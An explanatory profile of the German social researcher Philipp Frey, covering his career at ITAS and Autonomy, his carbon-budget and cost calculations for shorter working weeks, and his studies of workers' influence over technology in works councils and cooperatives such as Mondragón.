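# Philipp Frey: his career and his research on automation, working time and workers' say over technology

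## Who is Philipp Frey, and how did his career develop?

Philipp Frey is a German social researcher who studies automation, working time, and how much say employees have over the technology they work with. He is a researcher at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis, part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and has written policy papers for the British think tank Autonomy. He argues that the same gain in productivity can lead to layoffs or to a shorter working week, depending on who controls the technology and for what purpose. The Austrian daily *Der Standard* reported on one of his Autonomy papers, *The Ecological Limits of Work* (2019), under a headline about a nine-hour working week. The notes to his interview on the podcast Future Histories link to that report.

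Philipp Frey is a different person from Carl Benedikt Frey, the Oxford economist who co-wrote *The Future of Employment* in 2013, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Professor Carl-Benedikt Frey*. *The Future of Employment* estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation.

### ITAS and technology assessment

Frey's employer, ITAS, practises technology assessment, which studies the consequences of technologies and advises parliaments, governments and the public on them. ITAS looks especially for systemic and unintended effects and turns its findings into policy and design options for decision-makers, according to 3DMM2O's *Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis*, a short profile on a research cluster's website. ITAS lists the German and European Parliaments among the bodies it advises. The philosopher Armin Grunwald, who supervised Frey's doctorate,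 has headed both ITAS and the German Parliament's technology assessment office, according to the Balsillie School's *Armin Grunwald*.

In his doctoral thesis, *Towards an Automated (Anti-)Utopia?*, Frey (2024) says the field should make public debate about technological change better informed and identify alternative policies, so that a democracy has options to choose between. The second task allows him, within an advisory institute, to work out options that neither government nor industry has proposed.

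His Marxist vocabulary also fits in at ITAS in Karlsruhe. The institute's *Work and technology*, the description of a project that began in 2009, starts from Marx's idea of technology as a "productive force", which includes workers' qualifications, the division of labour and the organisation of work as well as machines. Bettina-Johanna Krings leads the project, and Frey, Linda Nierling and António Brandão Moniz joined her on it.

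### From doctoral student to staff researcher

Frey's earlier degrees and the date on which ITAS first employed him are hard to establish. His author notes of 2023 and 2026 omit them, and a search turns up no ITAS staff page for him, though several of his colleagues have one. The datable record starts in 2017, when he published a chapter on automation as the dream or nightmare of the emancipatory left in a book that the sociologist Simon Schaupp co-edited. Frey was also on the team of a policy advice project that ran from 2017 to 2019, along with Krings, Nierling and Moniz. According to ITAS's *Policy advice in the research field "Technologization of work"*, the team kept a "radar" of labour research in Germany and helped Projektträger Karlsruhe, an agency that manages research funding, to draw up a roadmap of future topics.

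Frey's *Towards an automated (anti-)utopia?*, a set of undated slides from early in his doctorate, places him in the "Work and Technology" project, a working group on robotics, and a project called "Visions as socio-epistemic practices". Andreas Lösch and Knud Böhle led the visions project, which aimed, according to ITAS's *New project*, to give "vision assessment" a firmer theoretical basis and make it a usable method. Vision assessment assumes that a picture of the future, whether a scenario, a prototype or a slogan such as "Industry 4.0", already influences decisions. An assessor therefore examines its assumptions and politics more than whether the prediction will come true.

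Frey applied this to technological unemployment, meaning job loss caused by machines replacing workers faster than new work appears. He wanted to know which futures dominate the debate about it and what is missing from them. His preliminary answer in the slides was that people talked almost exclusively about economic growth and competition on the world market. At that stage he ruled out any economic modelling of his own and planned to compare Germany with the United States. The finished thesis concentrates on the German debate instead. It also has a long policy chapter that was not in the original outline, built largely around papers he had published in the meantime.

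He continued to work in vision research for some years. ITAS's *Socio-technical futures as socio-epistemic practices* lists him on the team of a later project under Lösch, from 2020 to 2022. Frey, Dobroc and colleagues' *Vision Assessment*, a German book on the theory of the method, names him first among its seven authors.

A scholarship from the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation supported the doctorate, and Frey writes that without it the thesis would hardly have been possible in this form. He also spent time at King's College London as a guest of Nick Srnicek, who wrote *Inventing the Future* (2015), a left-wing case for automating as much work as possible, with Alex Williams. Frey credits Srnicek with drawing his attention to the study of technological development. But the thesis faults the British techno-optimists for neglecting ecology, and Frey, Gnisa and Puccini (2026), in *Arbeit, Technik,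 reflexive Emanzipation* ("Work, technology, reflexive emancipation"), cite *Inventing the Future* as an automation utopia that takes too little account of ecological costs. Grunwald was the first examiner of the thesis and Srnicek the second. The oral examination took place on 4 April 2024, and the degree is a Dr. phil. from KIT's faculty of humanities and social sciences.

By August 2023, before the examination, Frey was a staff researcher in the ITAS group "Digital Technologies and Societal Change". The group is headed by Linda Nierling, who has been at the institute since 2005 (ITAS, *Dr. Linda Nierling*). It studies the governance of artificial intelligence and the digitalisation of work, among other subjects (ITAS, *Research group "Digital Technologies and Societal Change" (DigIT)*). According to the author note to the March 2026 article, Frey still held a research post at ITAS, and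 his interests were the future of work, economic democracy and innovation, and shorter working hours.

Frey's closest collaborator in these years has been Felix Gnisa, a sociologist of work who came to ITAS in 2022. ITAS's *Dr. Felix Gnisa* lists their joint publications on how employees can shape technology and company strategy. These begin in 2023 with an article on workers' plans for alternative production in the 1970s and continue into 2026 with studies of German works councils (the elected bodies that represent employees within a company), the Basque cooperative group Mondragón and a digitalisation agreement at the clothing retailer H&M. Nierling co-wrote a 2024 article with them on democratic technology design at work. Frey's connection with Krings goes back further, as she was one of the group leaders under whom he wrote his thesis. In it, he thanks her for continued advice and for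 "gentle insistence" that he keep his goals in view. Frey has worked with Moniz on the "Work and Technology" and policy advice projects.

### Autonomy and the idea of post-work

Will Stronge and Kyle Lewis founded Autonomy in 2017. On Think Tanks' *The Autonomy Institute* describes it as an independent, progressive, non-profit research organisation that works on climate change, the future of work and economic planning, and mainly produces data analysis and policy proposals. It also campaigns, and a shorter working week is one of its long-standing causes.

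Frey's title at Autonomy was "research affiliate". Neither his undated openDemocracy author page, *Philipp Frey*, nor his own notes explain the term, but his work gives some idea of what it involved. He wrote papers that Autonomy published, and he translated and edited the German version of its report on the British four-day-week trial, Lewis, Stronge and colleagues' *Die Vier-Tage-Woche im Vereinigten Königreich* (2023). He signed the August 2023 preface to that edition with the title after his job at ITAS, which suggests an ongoing association rather than a second job. The March 2026 author note omits Autonomy, but academic journals often print only an author's main post, so it is unclear whether the association continues.

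Stronge has been Frey's main partner in Britain. Frey thanks him in the thesis for building a platform for progressive research on work and for copy-editing the manuscript. Stronge also helped give "post-work" its current meaning, the view that society should depend less on paid work and enlarge free time. openDemocracy's *Will Stronge* announced a primer on the idea, written with the philosopher Helen Hester and due in 2019. Frey and his co-authors cite a book on the subject by the pair, dated 2025.

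Post-work thought also has German roots, which Frey has worked to recover. Marx separated a "realm of necessity", the labour that human needs impose, from a "realm of freedom" that begins where such labour stops, and he considered a shorter working day the basic condition of freedom. Yet he partly justified free time as a way to develop the forces of production faster. Theodor W. Adorno, the Frankfurt School philosopher, dropped that justification. He distrusted the idea that liberated people would be tirelessly busy, and preferred leisure to what he called a blind fury of making things. Frey and colleagues call Adorno's view an anti-productivist post-work utopia.

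But they do not think that work can disappear. Even standardised factory processes need people to keep the machines running, often in monotonous jobs. Care for other people is difficult to automate, and most of society considers automating it undesirable. That puts Frey at the cautious end of post-work thinking. He wants fewer hours of necessary labour and better conditions in the hours that remain.

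### The Zentrum Emanzipatorische Technikforschung

While still a doctoral student, Frey helped set up the Zentrum Emanzipatorische Technikforschung (Centre for Emancipatory Technology Studies), or ZET. Its founding conference took place on 7 and 8 September 2018 in the trade union building in Munich. The conference flyer, Zentrum Emanzipatorische Technikforschung's *Technikpolitik von unten* (2018) ("Technology politics from below"), describes ZET as a German-speaking academic network with a plural but decidedly left-wing outlook. Its founders objected that public debate about technology had narrowed to competitiveness, and they wanted to present alternatives to the public. Frey gave the opening talk, on why such a centre should exist, and Stronge gave the evening lecture. Panels between the two covered hackers and makers, digital work, and union strategy. The Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, the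 trade-union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation and the Munich branch of the education union GEW helped pay for the conference.

A few weeks later, Nowak (2018) introduced Frey as the centre's chair in *Digital ist besser* ("Digital is better"), an article in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*. Nowak contrasted the ZET with a current on the German left that sees digitalisation mainly as surveillance and calls for a counter-attack. Schaupp, another founder, told him that technology results from struggles over power, and that the harm it does to employees comes from its political and economic setting. The more modest practical demands were that companies disclose how their algorithms work and that employees gain a legal say in how technology is designed. Frey was still on the centre's board around January 2022.

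Frey, Schaupp and Wenten (2021) set out the group's ideas most fully in *Towards Emancipatory Technology Studies*, published in the journal *NanoEthics*. They proposed a research programme on how technology could reduce domination and who would have to control it for that to happen. Klara-Aylin Wenten was then at the Technical University of Munich.

Frey and his co-authors begin by criticising their fellow critical scholars, who have often responded to techno-utopian promises and the digital monitoring of workers only by debunking the promises, and have sometimes rejected technical progress altogether. They argue that this gets the causation backwards, because it treats technology as the cause of social ills when technology is itself the product of social conflict. Their example is unemployment. When robots replace people, a society's material wealth does not fall and should grow, since companies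 automate to raise productivity. Meeting people's needs with less labour looks like a calamity only in a society where most people depend on wages to live.

The point is good, but it moves quickly from the wealth of a society to the welfare of its members. A machinist whose trade disappears loses income, standing and bargaining power even if total output rises, and does not automatically get a share of the increase. Frey and his co-authors know this, and they say they do not believe technology alone will liberate people. They borrow the philosopher Ernst Bloch's phrase "militant optimism" to describe holding on to what is possible without assuming that it will happen.

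The more contentious half of the article is about how to do research. Much workplace research in this tradition brings managers and employees together in "dialogue conferences", where rank is not supposed to matter and the better argument is supposed to win. Frey, Schaupp and Wenten object that the wage relation between employer and employee still holds during these conferences. They argue that declaring a meeting free of power can even strengthen the powerful, because its results then look democratic. They add that managers decide which researchers get into a company, so projects that begin as critical often end up serving management. They want researchers to stop acting as neutral mediators and work openly to strengthen the weaker side.

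A researcher who picks a side beforehand may find what suits that side. The three authors answer that nobody in a workplace is a neutral observer, and that scholars should reflect on their own standpoint and on whose voices they leave out. This gives researchers a reason to be candid about bias but does little to limit it. The article sets out a programme rather than reporting an empirical study, and it offers no procedure for handling results that workers or unions would dislike. Its position is also a little hard to reconcile with a career in an institute whose advice has to be acceptable to parliaments whatever their political makeup. Frey had already addressed that problem in 2020, in a chapter on neutrality and objectivity in technology assessment, written with a co-author named Krüger for a book that Nierling co-edited.

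Since 2022, the German Research Foundation (DFG) has supported the programme with public funding for an academic network of the same name. The DFG entry, *Emancipatory Technology Studies*, lists Yannick Kalff as applicant and Sebastian Sevignani, who moderated a panel at the Munich conference, as co-investigator. It does not mention Frey, though in the thesis he thanks Kalff, Schaupp and Wenten for years of close collaboration inside and outside the ZET.

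### Political ties

In August 2023, Frey chaired the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation in Baden-Württemberg, the state where Karlsruhe is located. German parties have associated foundations for political education and scholarships, and this one is close to Die Linke, the country's main party to the left of the Social Democrats. The chair is not a party office, and neither his 2023 nor his 2026 author note lists a party membership. The 2026 note does not mention the foundation.

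The same foundation supported his doctorate, helped to pay for the ZET's first conference and published his German edition of the four-day-week report. In his preface to that edition, he writes as an advocate. He urges unions and progressive parties to campaign for a four-day week in the streets, in workplaces and in parliaments, and suggests that public trials could show the practical value of having the left in government. This doesn't make his figures wrong, but he had chosen the goal of his policy papers before doing the calculations, so the assumptions behind them deserve closer scrutiny than they received in the headlines.

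## How does he argue for a shorter working week?

Frey makes a climate case and a labour-market case for shorter hours, and the two do not fit together neatly. He made the climate case first, in *The Ecological Limits of Work* (Frey, 2019), where he asked how much work the climate can bear, given how productive and how polluting today's economies are. In most debates about automation, politicians ask instead how much growth an economy needs so that everyone can keep a 40-hour job.

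### A carbon budget for working hours

His calculation starts from an allowance of 1,610 kg of CO2-equivalent per person per year, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. Frey took the figure from a 2018 study by O'Neill and colleagues, who considered it compatible with a limit of 2°C of warming. The formula is:

sustainable hours per head = carbon budget per head ÷ (emissions per dollar of GDP × GDP per hour worked)

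Dividing the budget by emissions per dollar gives the GDP per person that the climate allows. Dividing that by GDP per hour turns it into hours. These are yearly hours averaged over the whole population, children and pensioners included, so they look oddly low. To get a full-time week, Frey assumes that everyone's hours shrink in the same proportion:

sustainable week = present full-time week × sustainable hours per head ÷ actual hours per head

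An imaginary economy with round figures illustrates the calculation. It emits 0.25 kg per dollar of GDP and produces $60 per hour of work, and its people work an average of 700 hours a year. The budget of 1,610 kg per head allows a GDP of $6,440 per head (1,610 ÷ 0.25), which takes about 107 hours to produce. That is about 15% of 700, so a full-time week of 40 hours falls to about 6.

Using OECD data for 2016, Frey calculated close to 12 hours a week for Sweden and less for Germany, the United Kingdom and the OECD average. In the thesis he gives the range as 6 to 12 hours. He pointed out that old utopias are closer to these figures than the 40-hour week is. Marx's son-in-law Paul Lafargue demanded a three-hour day in the 1880s, and John Maynard Keynes imagined a 15-hour week in 1930.

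Frey wrote that shorter hours alone would probably not be enough as a climate plan, and that jobs would also have to move out of fossil fuels and manufacturing and into services and work such as reforestation. He also considered the budget generous because it assumes a world of 7 billion people and a 2°C limit instead of 1.5°C. If the remaining work had to be shared with the unemployed, even Swedes would have to work well under ten hours a week.

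### What the formula rests on

The formula seems to weigh productivity against pollution, but productivity cancels out. A country's emissions per head are its emissions per dollar, times dollars per hour, times hours per head. Substitute that into the two steps above and this remains:

sustainable week = present week × carbon budget per head ÷ actual emissions per head

The imaginary economy emits 10,500 kg per head (0.25 × 60 × 700), and 40 × 1,610 ÷ 10,500 again gives about 6 hours. Frey's later papers put the German full-time week at 38.18 hours and German emissions at 8.56 tonnes of CO2 per head in 2018. With those figures, the same calculation gives a working week of about 7.2 hours. Including other greenhouse gases would shorten the week further.

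So the calculation expresses the emissions gap in working hours. A country that emits six times its budget must work a sixth as long, and its productivity matters only through its effect on emissions. Frey would also have avoided a mistake by using the short version, because it needs no currency conversion. He reports in the thesis that two of his OECD data sets used different base years for converting currencies, although correcting this hardly changed the results.

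Frey's result then depends on the assumption that emissions fall in strict proportion to hours, but the studies he cites give other ratios. Nässén and Larsson estimated that a 1% cut in hours goes with 0.8% lower greenhouse gas emissions. For the same cut, Knight, Rosa and Schor found a 1.46% smaller carbon footprint but only 0.42% lower CO2 emissions. The footprint covers what a country consumes, including imports, while the emissions figure covers what it produces. Frey's OECD data also count emissions where production takes place, so the 0.42% figure, less than half the 1% he assumes, is the closest match to his method.

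Suppose each ratio held all the way down to very short weeks, which no existing economy can confirm. The imaginary economy would then have these limits:

| Fall in emissions per 1% cut in hours | Where the ratio comes from | Sustainable week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Frey's assumption | 6.1 hours |
| 0.8% | Greenhouse gases, Swedish households | 3.8 hours |
| 0.42% | CO2 from a country's own production | about half an hour |
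| 1.46% | Carbon footprint, including imports | 11.1 hours |

That range is far too wide to use for setting the length of the working week. In all the estimates, though, fewer hours go together with lower emissions, and only this modest claim in the paper is well supported.

### Free time and lost income

In the thesis, Frey calls the results shocking. Applying them would cut GDP per head by more than two thirds even in Sweden, and he finds it hard to imagine how a society could sustain that. Tim Worstall of the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, had objected that the public would not accept living on a quarter of its income. Frey accepts this, and now values the paper mainly for bringing a different way of thinking about sustainability into the automation debate.

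Frey has less patience with another objection he often heard from sustainability researchers, that people with more free time would just fly off on short holidays. He answers that people who work a quarter of their present hours will also earn much less, and that every flight needs the labour of other people, from baggage handlers to refinery workers. He adds that only 8% of German adults are frequent flyers and nearly two thirds hardly ever fly.

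This is a good answer to the objection for a nine-hour week, but not for the four-day week that Frey campaigns for, because workers who keep their full pay and gain a day off can still afford to fly. Frey accepts that such rebound effects need more research, and he wants governments to make low-carbon leisure cheaper by subsidising public transport, swimming pools and museums. He notes that a full-price train ticket from Berlin to Karlsruhe cost over €140, while budget airlines advertised European flights for under €10.

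He also concedes that an average hides large differences between jobs. An hour in a coal plant adds emissions, while an hour planting trees may remove them. He therefore points to work by Mario Candeias, Stephan Krull and others on converting car factories to make trains and buses. A harsher idea of his own is to close companies temporarily when they exceed their emissions allowance, while the state supports the workers' wages. His precedents are the Covid lockdowns and the three-day week that Edward Heath's government imposed on Britain in 1974.

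As Frey says, a carbon budget is a standard from outside the worker's life, and he would like research on how much work is good for people. He cites studies by Kajitani, McKenzie and Sakata of Australians aged 40 and over, in which measures of health and mental ability peaked at between 15 and 29 hours of work a week. People who worked more than 44 hours did worse on cognitive tests than the unemployed.

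### A carbon tax that pays people back

Since shorter hours would not be enough, Frey also looked for a way to make pollution expensive without hurting the poor. He wrote *Toll Gates and Money Pumps* (2022) with Luiz Garcia of Autonomy, who restructured the data. They modelled a tax on the emissions behind everything people buy, with the revenue shared equally among everyone as a kind of green basic income. People with below-average emissions would get back more than they paid in tax, at the expense of those with above-average emissions.

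In Germany alone, the scheme would leave 70% of the population better off at €195 a tonne. Incomes in the poorest tenth would rise by almost 15%, and the top 1% would lose about 12%. Frey and Garcia also modelled a worldwide version at $137 a tonne, the Swedish rate. By their calculation, it would raise the incomes of 3.8 billion people by at least 10% and end extreme poverty, defined as living on less than $1.90 a day. But Mongolia would lose the equivalent of 63% of its GDP, and Iran 22%.

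The global totals are inconsistent. Frey and Garcia say that the tax would raise $2.69 trillion, or about $354 for each of the 7.6 billion people in the model. Yet they put the payment at close to $800 a year for people who emit almost nothing. The claim about poverty depends on the higher figure, because $1.90 a day is $694 a year. Perhaps the $2.69 trillion covers only the money moving from net payers to net recipients, but they present it as the total raised.

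In the thesis, Frey also raises the problem that a successful carbon tax brings in less revenue as emissions fall. He admits there that the global scheme is "utopian in the pejorative sense" in terms of its chances of being adopted.

### What a 30-hour week would cost

The labour-market case starts from a trend that stopped. West German full-time hours fell from 48 a week in the 1950s to around 38 at the end of the 1980s, and have stayed there since. Frey wants the fall to resume until full-time work means 30 hours, and he wrote two papers on the cost, both as sole author. (He also has his name on *Time for Change*, a 2020 paper about Britain with four co-authors, but says that he played only a minor role in it.)

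In *Zeit für Veränderung!* (2021), Frey models a cut in the German public sector's working week from 39.2 to 30 hours over ten years. He assumes that more efficient work makes up for half of the lost hours and that new staff cover the other half. On these assumptions, the cut would create 610,000 extra full-time jobs and cost about €11.4 billion more in the final year, or 4% of the public wage bill.

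The cost is this low because workers' wages would rise only with inflation for ten years, though they would take no pay cut. In Frey's comparison scenario, real wages grow by 1% a year, so workers would end the decade earning about 10% less than they otherwise would. If they got those rises as well, the extra cost would be €46.8 billion. Frey publishes both figures, but the executive summary gives the €11 billion.

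He then subtracts the money that returns to the state. About 60 cents of every extra euro in wages comes back as taxes and social contributions, and he counts a saving of roughly €9,000 a year for each new job, assuming that an unemployed person fills every one. Under these assumptions, the cheaper version leaves the state about €0.9 billion better off in the final year, and the more expensive one costs it around €13 billion.

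*Mehr Zeit für Veränderung!*, which was still awaiting publication when the thesis appeared, extends the plan to private companies. The state would pay all of a company's extra wage costs at first, then ten percentage points less each year. Frey calculates that this would create 3.6 million jobs and never cost more than €8.7 billion a year. Over the decade, the state would pay €59.7 billion in subsidies and take in up to €86.9 billion in taxes and contributions. The calculation leaves out the tax the state would lose if employers paid the higher wages out of profits.

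Germany might also run short of workers, since the two plans together create 4.2 million jobs and Frey counts 3.4 million unemployed. He welcomes a moderate labour shortage because employers would then have to compete for staff with better conditions and invest in labour-saving machines. This reasoning works for a factory but less obviously for a hospital, which can't automate most nursing. However, Frey cites a survey-based study suggesting that hundreds of thousands of former care workers might return if conditions improved. Most of them preferred a 30-hour week.

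Companies could also respond to a shorter week with more overtime. German employees worked nearly 1.9 billion hours of overtime in 2019, equivalent to over a million full-time jobs, and more than half of those hours were unpaid. Frey therefore wants tighter limits, proper recording of hours and perhaps a 50% overtime premium. He would also count breaks and an average commute as working time. Commuting takes 52 minutes a day on average, so by his reckoning the labour movement has still not won its eight-hour day.

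### The British trial

Real workplaces can test Frey's assumption about efficiency. He thinks Iceland's experience has already shown it to be too cautious, since most of the public sector there moved to a 35-hour week without hiring many more people. The larger test for private companies ran in Britain from June to December 2022.

Lewis and colleagues report on 61 companies with about 2,900 employees. Each company kept pay at 100% and cut hours substantially, but could choose how: some closed on Fridays, while others staggered days off or averaged hours over the year. They had two months of workshops and mentoring first. Frey, the editor of the German edition, did not run the study. Juliet Schor, Wen Fan and Guolin Gu of Boston College and Orla Kelly of University College Dublin did the quantitative research. A team led from Cambridge, with David Frayne and Brendan Burchell among its members,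 did the interviews. (Schor is also a co-author of the emissions estimates of 0.42% and 1.46%.)

At the end of the trial, 56 of the 61 companies were continuing with the four-day week, and 18 of those had made it permanent. Compared with the start, 39% of employees were less stressed and 71% had less burnout. The number of employees leaving fell by 57%. Revenue rose by an average of 1.4% over the trial in the companies that supplied figures. No amount of money would persuade 15% of employees to go back to five days.

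These numbers are impressive, but the companies volunteered, and their managers probably already expected the trial to work. Because nobody assigned firms at random to a four-day or a five-day week, it is hard to separate the effect of the shorter week from that of the coaching or the economy in 2022. Employees who wanted to keep their day off also had a reason to answer the surveys favourably. The research team was not independent either. According to Frey's preface, researchers from Boston, Cambridge and Autonomy helped the companies plan the change, and Autonomy campaigns for shorter hours.

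In his preface, Frey concludes that the four-day week works across industries, skill levels and company sizes. He is more cautious in a footnote to the summary, where he writes that shorter hours did not harm output, but that the study did not establish whether they helped to raise revenue. The footnote is closer to the evidence, though even "did not harm" is a strong claim without a control group.

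The trial also creates a difficulty for his wider argument. Its slogan was 100% of the pay for 80% of the time and 100% of the output. If companies manage this, the policy costs less, but they have no need to hire anyone, so the 4.2 million jobs in his cost papers would not be created. Because they would produce as much as before, their emissions need not fall much either, which weakens the climate case Frey began with.

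### Making automation pay for free time

If shorter hours depend on higher productivity, companies have to raise it. Frey thinks many German companies don't, because low wages make labour cheaper than machines. He proposes a remedy in two more of his papers, *Drawing the Line* and *TRANSFORM Germany*, which were also awaiting publication when the thesis appeared.

*Drawing the Line* combines a carbon price with much higher minimum wages. Frey calculates that Germany's minimum wage in 2019 would have had to be €17.57 an hour, rather than €9.19, for an average working life to earn a pension above basic state support. A worker with 45 years at 40 hours a week would have needed only €11.51. Frey's higher figure uses the actual averages of 39 years and about 30 hours a week, so the short week he argues for is part of the reason it is so high.

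TRANSFORM is the public agency that would help companies cope. It would invest €93.6 billion a year for ten years in automation and cleaner production, and take shares in the companies in return. The companies would have to sign collective wage agreements and work towards a four-day week. Half the agency's returns would be reinvested, and the other half would go to everyone living in Germany as a "universal basic dividend". Frey would raise most of the agency's funding from the wealthy, through a one-off levy and changes to the tax system.

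Frey set the size of the whole programme, €1,393 billion including ordinary infrastructure, by matching the share of GDP that Roosevelt spent on the New Deal. The figure reflects his ambition rather than an estimate of how much German companies could usefully absorb. The dividend would be small, at €22 per person in the second year and €249, or about €21 a month, in the eleventh. Even these amounts assume a real return of 4% a year. Frey calls that conservative because Norway's state fund has earned 4.6%, but the Norwegian fund isn't meant to rescue unproductive companies. For most employees, the condition about the four-day week would be worth far more than the dividend.

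### Winning support

Frey wants unions to fight for collective cuts in working hours. Many recent German agreements instead let individuals swap pay for time off, which appeals mainly to people who can afford it. His model is the union action programme of 1955, which made the five-day week a common goal when, as he tells it, the unions had weaknesses similar to today's. He also hopes that shorter hours can unite groups that rarely campaign together. He has discussed the idea with trade unionists and climate activists, and once on a panel called "Sabbath for everyone!", where other speakers made the theological case for it.

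He had less success with the political parties. He had aimed the public-sector paper at a possible coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and the Left after the 2021 election. Serpil Midyatli, a deputy leader of the Social Democrats, responded warmly, but interest faded as the Left sank in the polls and such a coalition became unlikely. Frey also blames his mistake of publishing a paper about the German budget in English, with only a summary in German.

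## What has he found about workers' influence on technology and AI?

Frey's plans for shorter hours depend on a government willing to adopt them. Since 2022 he has mostly studied what employees can achieve inside companies, where managers choose the machines and software. He had argued for such research earlier. In *Demokratisierung von Technik ohne Wirtschaftsdemokratie?* (2020), Frey, Schneider and Wadephul wrote that technology assessment already aims to make technological change more democratic, and that this should include the economy. In *Digitale Wirtschaftsdemokratie* (2022), Schneider and Frey pointed out that companies' choices of technology affect everyone. These choices determine what people see on social media and whether a carmaker switches to buses, and employees notice the results in their workload and health.

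### What a works council can do

Co-determination gives German employees a legal say in how their companies are run. It takes two main forms, according to IAB-Forum's *Codetermination at plant level*. Employee representatives sit on companies' supervisory boards, and works councils take part in decisions on economic, social and staff matters.

In their March 2026 article on work and emancipation, Frey and colleagues describe a works council's role in co-determination as normally limited to checking whether an investment's social effects are acceptable after managers have decided on it. When a company introduces an AI system, the council can examine the proposal, negotiate safeguards and press for retraining, as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* explains. If an insurer buys software that drafts replies to customers and records how long each clerk takes, for example,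 the council can bargain over the recording, but it can't make the insurer buy a different product or spend the money on staff.

This is a greater handicap with AI than with older machines. Frey, Gnisa and Nierling (2024), in *Demokratische Technikgestaltung in der Arbeitswelt* ("Democratic technology design in the world of work"), write that complex, self-learning systems increasingly strain the established methods. Works councils often don't know what management wants a new technology for. If a system keeps changing after installation, an agreement based on what it did at first may soon be of little use.

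### Two projects at ITAS

Frey led a project on this problem from 2022 to 2024 with Nierling, Gnisa and Arjita Mital, funded by the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation. According to ITAS's *Visions and best practices for the digital transformation*, the team wanted to know whether employee representatives in ordinary companies could use methods from cooperatives and employee-owned firms. They conducted interviews and case studies and held workshops for trade unionists and shop stewards. The 2024 article draws on 30 interviews with employee representatives, developers, managers and staff at different skill levels.

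Frey had a smaller part in KARL, a project on AI at work and in education in the Karlsruhe region. Krings leads the ITAS team, which includes Frey and Moniz. Funding from the federal research ministry runs from 2021 to 2026, and the partners include companies such as the sensor maker SICK. ITAS's *Artificial Intelligence for Working and Learning in the Karlsruhe Region (KARL)* lists the institute's tasks as working out ethical premises, drawing up a list of criteria and preparing a method for observing AI in selected workplaces. One stated goal is that AI should not eliminate jobs, which is more cautious than Frey's own position. He would gladly let machines take over work if employees got the free time.

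KARL's publication list omits authors' names and includes talks about balcony solar panels, so it can't establish Frey's opinions on AI.

### Workers who drew up their own plans

In the 1970s, managers at the British arms manufacturer Lucas Aerospace planned to close sites as the government cut military spending. Union activists from different sites had formed a joint committee, the Combine, which responded with its own plan. According to Frey and his colleagues, the Combine sent out questionnaires and held meetings at every site. Teams of engineers and production workers then identified 150 products that Lucas could make instead of weapons, and developed blueprints, market studies and prototypes for some of them. Their ideas included heat pumps, wind turbines and hybrid engines, and Frey and his co-authors remark that the plan reads like a wish list for today's climate policy.

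The plan was never carried out, partly because the Combine could not win enough support from the Labour government. But workers at individual sites repeatedly prevented closures by pointing to the plan and mobilising their colleagues.

Frey's team compares Lucas with a car-parts factory in Florence that used to belong to the British group GKN. Its workers occupied the plant when management announced that it would close. They had no development department, so they worked with academics on plans to make bus parts, solar cells or equipment for producing hydrogen. They published the whole plan to rally supporters and pressure the new owner. The Combine had kept most of its plan secret, so that managers could not pick the ideas they liked and ignore the rest.

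In *Future in the Past* (2023), Frey and Gnisa discuss what German works councils could learn from the movement of the 1970s. They treat employees' knowledge as a source of power, because a company in trouble needs it and may have to offer something in return. However, both workforces were fighting closure, and both considered public investment decisive. It is much less clear what a works council could win with its own plan in a profitable company whose managers are content with their products.

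### Mondragón: votes on strategy, engineers on machines

In *Democratic Innovation in Mondragon*, Frey, Gnisa and Lopez (2026) asked how the cooperatives of the Mondragón group in the Basque Country combine democracy with efficiency. The group, founded in 1956, has 83 cooperatives and about 70,000 workers. The researchers interviewed eight people, some at the group's research and management institutions and the others at two cooperatives, a car-parts foundry with about 4,000 employees and a software firm with about 80. They chose two very different cooperatives because the economist Henry Hansmann had argued that democracy becomes less efficient when members' interests differ. If he is right, programmers in a small firm should find it easier to agree than the labourers, engineers and managers of a large foundry.

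In both firms, members vote on strategy and leave the details to specialists. Each member has one vote in a yearly assembly, which approves an innovation plan every four years. Members of the car-parts maker voted to move into components for electric cars and to build a new factory. Members also elect a governing council, which appoints the top managers. But engineers choose the machines, and shop-floor workers have no formal say in this. The car-parts maker uses time studies to set the pace of work at new machines, as many private companies do.

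Workers still have a good deal of informal influence. When a new process for recycling aluminium gave off unpleasant vapours, the social council, an elected body that represents employees' concerns, demanded a halt to the project. Engineers then found a way to clean the metal before melting it. The social council had no right to stop projects, but it had influence because managers knew they would need its members' votes for their next plan.

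Ownership also changes what workers want from technology. A discussion about how far to automate some industrial washing machines quickly ended in favour of more automation, because members share the profits and rarely have to fear for their jobs. When members of the software firm considered opening an office in Latin America, they worried mainly about how to control the people there, and were advised to have outside accountants check the books every three months. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that the members were neglecting other workers' interests to protect their own income. The group employs about 10,000 people in foreign subsidiaries, generally without the rights of members.

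Since a cooperative can rarely dismiss its members, it tends to change its products gradually and build on existing skills. When some experienced programmers at the software firm didn't want to switch to open-source development, managers gave them projects that suited the methods they knew.

The study explains well how the institutions fit together, but it covers workers' experience of them in less depth. Only one of the eight interviewees came from the shop floor. The researchers also relied on company figures to judge Mondragón's competitiveness and did not test whether democracy caused it. The group's best-known industrial cooperative, Fagor Electrodomésticos, went bankrupt in 2013. Frey and his co-authors conclude that market pressure makes the cooperatives organise work much as private businesses do, "albeit in a more humane form".

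### Couriers without an algorithm

A younger group of cooperatives has gone further in changing the technology itself. CoopCycle is a federation of about 70 bicycle-delivery cooperatives that share an app written by a team in Paris. The cooperatives decided against algorithmic management, in which software assigns and supervises the work. Dispatchers talk to couriers by walkie-talkie or messenger app instead, so a courier can complain about a long route or ask for a hilly one.

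The drawback is that these cooperatives can't handle as many orders as the big platforms. Most of those that Frey and colleagues studied therefore stopped delivering restaurant meals on demand and now carry goods that customers order in advance, such as groceries, medical supplies and spare parts. Couriers get their whole route at the start of a shift and can arrange much of the day themselves. The cooperatives had to change their business to give workers better technology, and Frey concludes that employees need influence over a company's strategy as well as its software.

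### From cooperatives to ordinary companies

German researchers call that kind of influence strategic co-determination. In a 2024 article in the journal Industrielle Beziehungen, Gnisa and Frey asked whether new institutions were going beyond Germany's "dual system", in which unions bargain over wages and works councils represent staff inside each company. Their examples include works councils in the car industry that managed their own innovation funds. Employees could use the money to develop products for the ecological transition without waiting for management to propose them.

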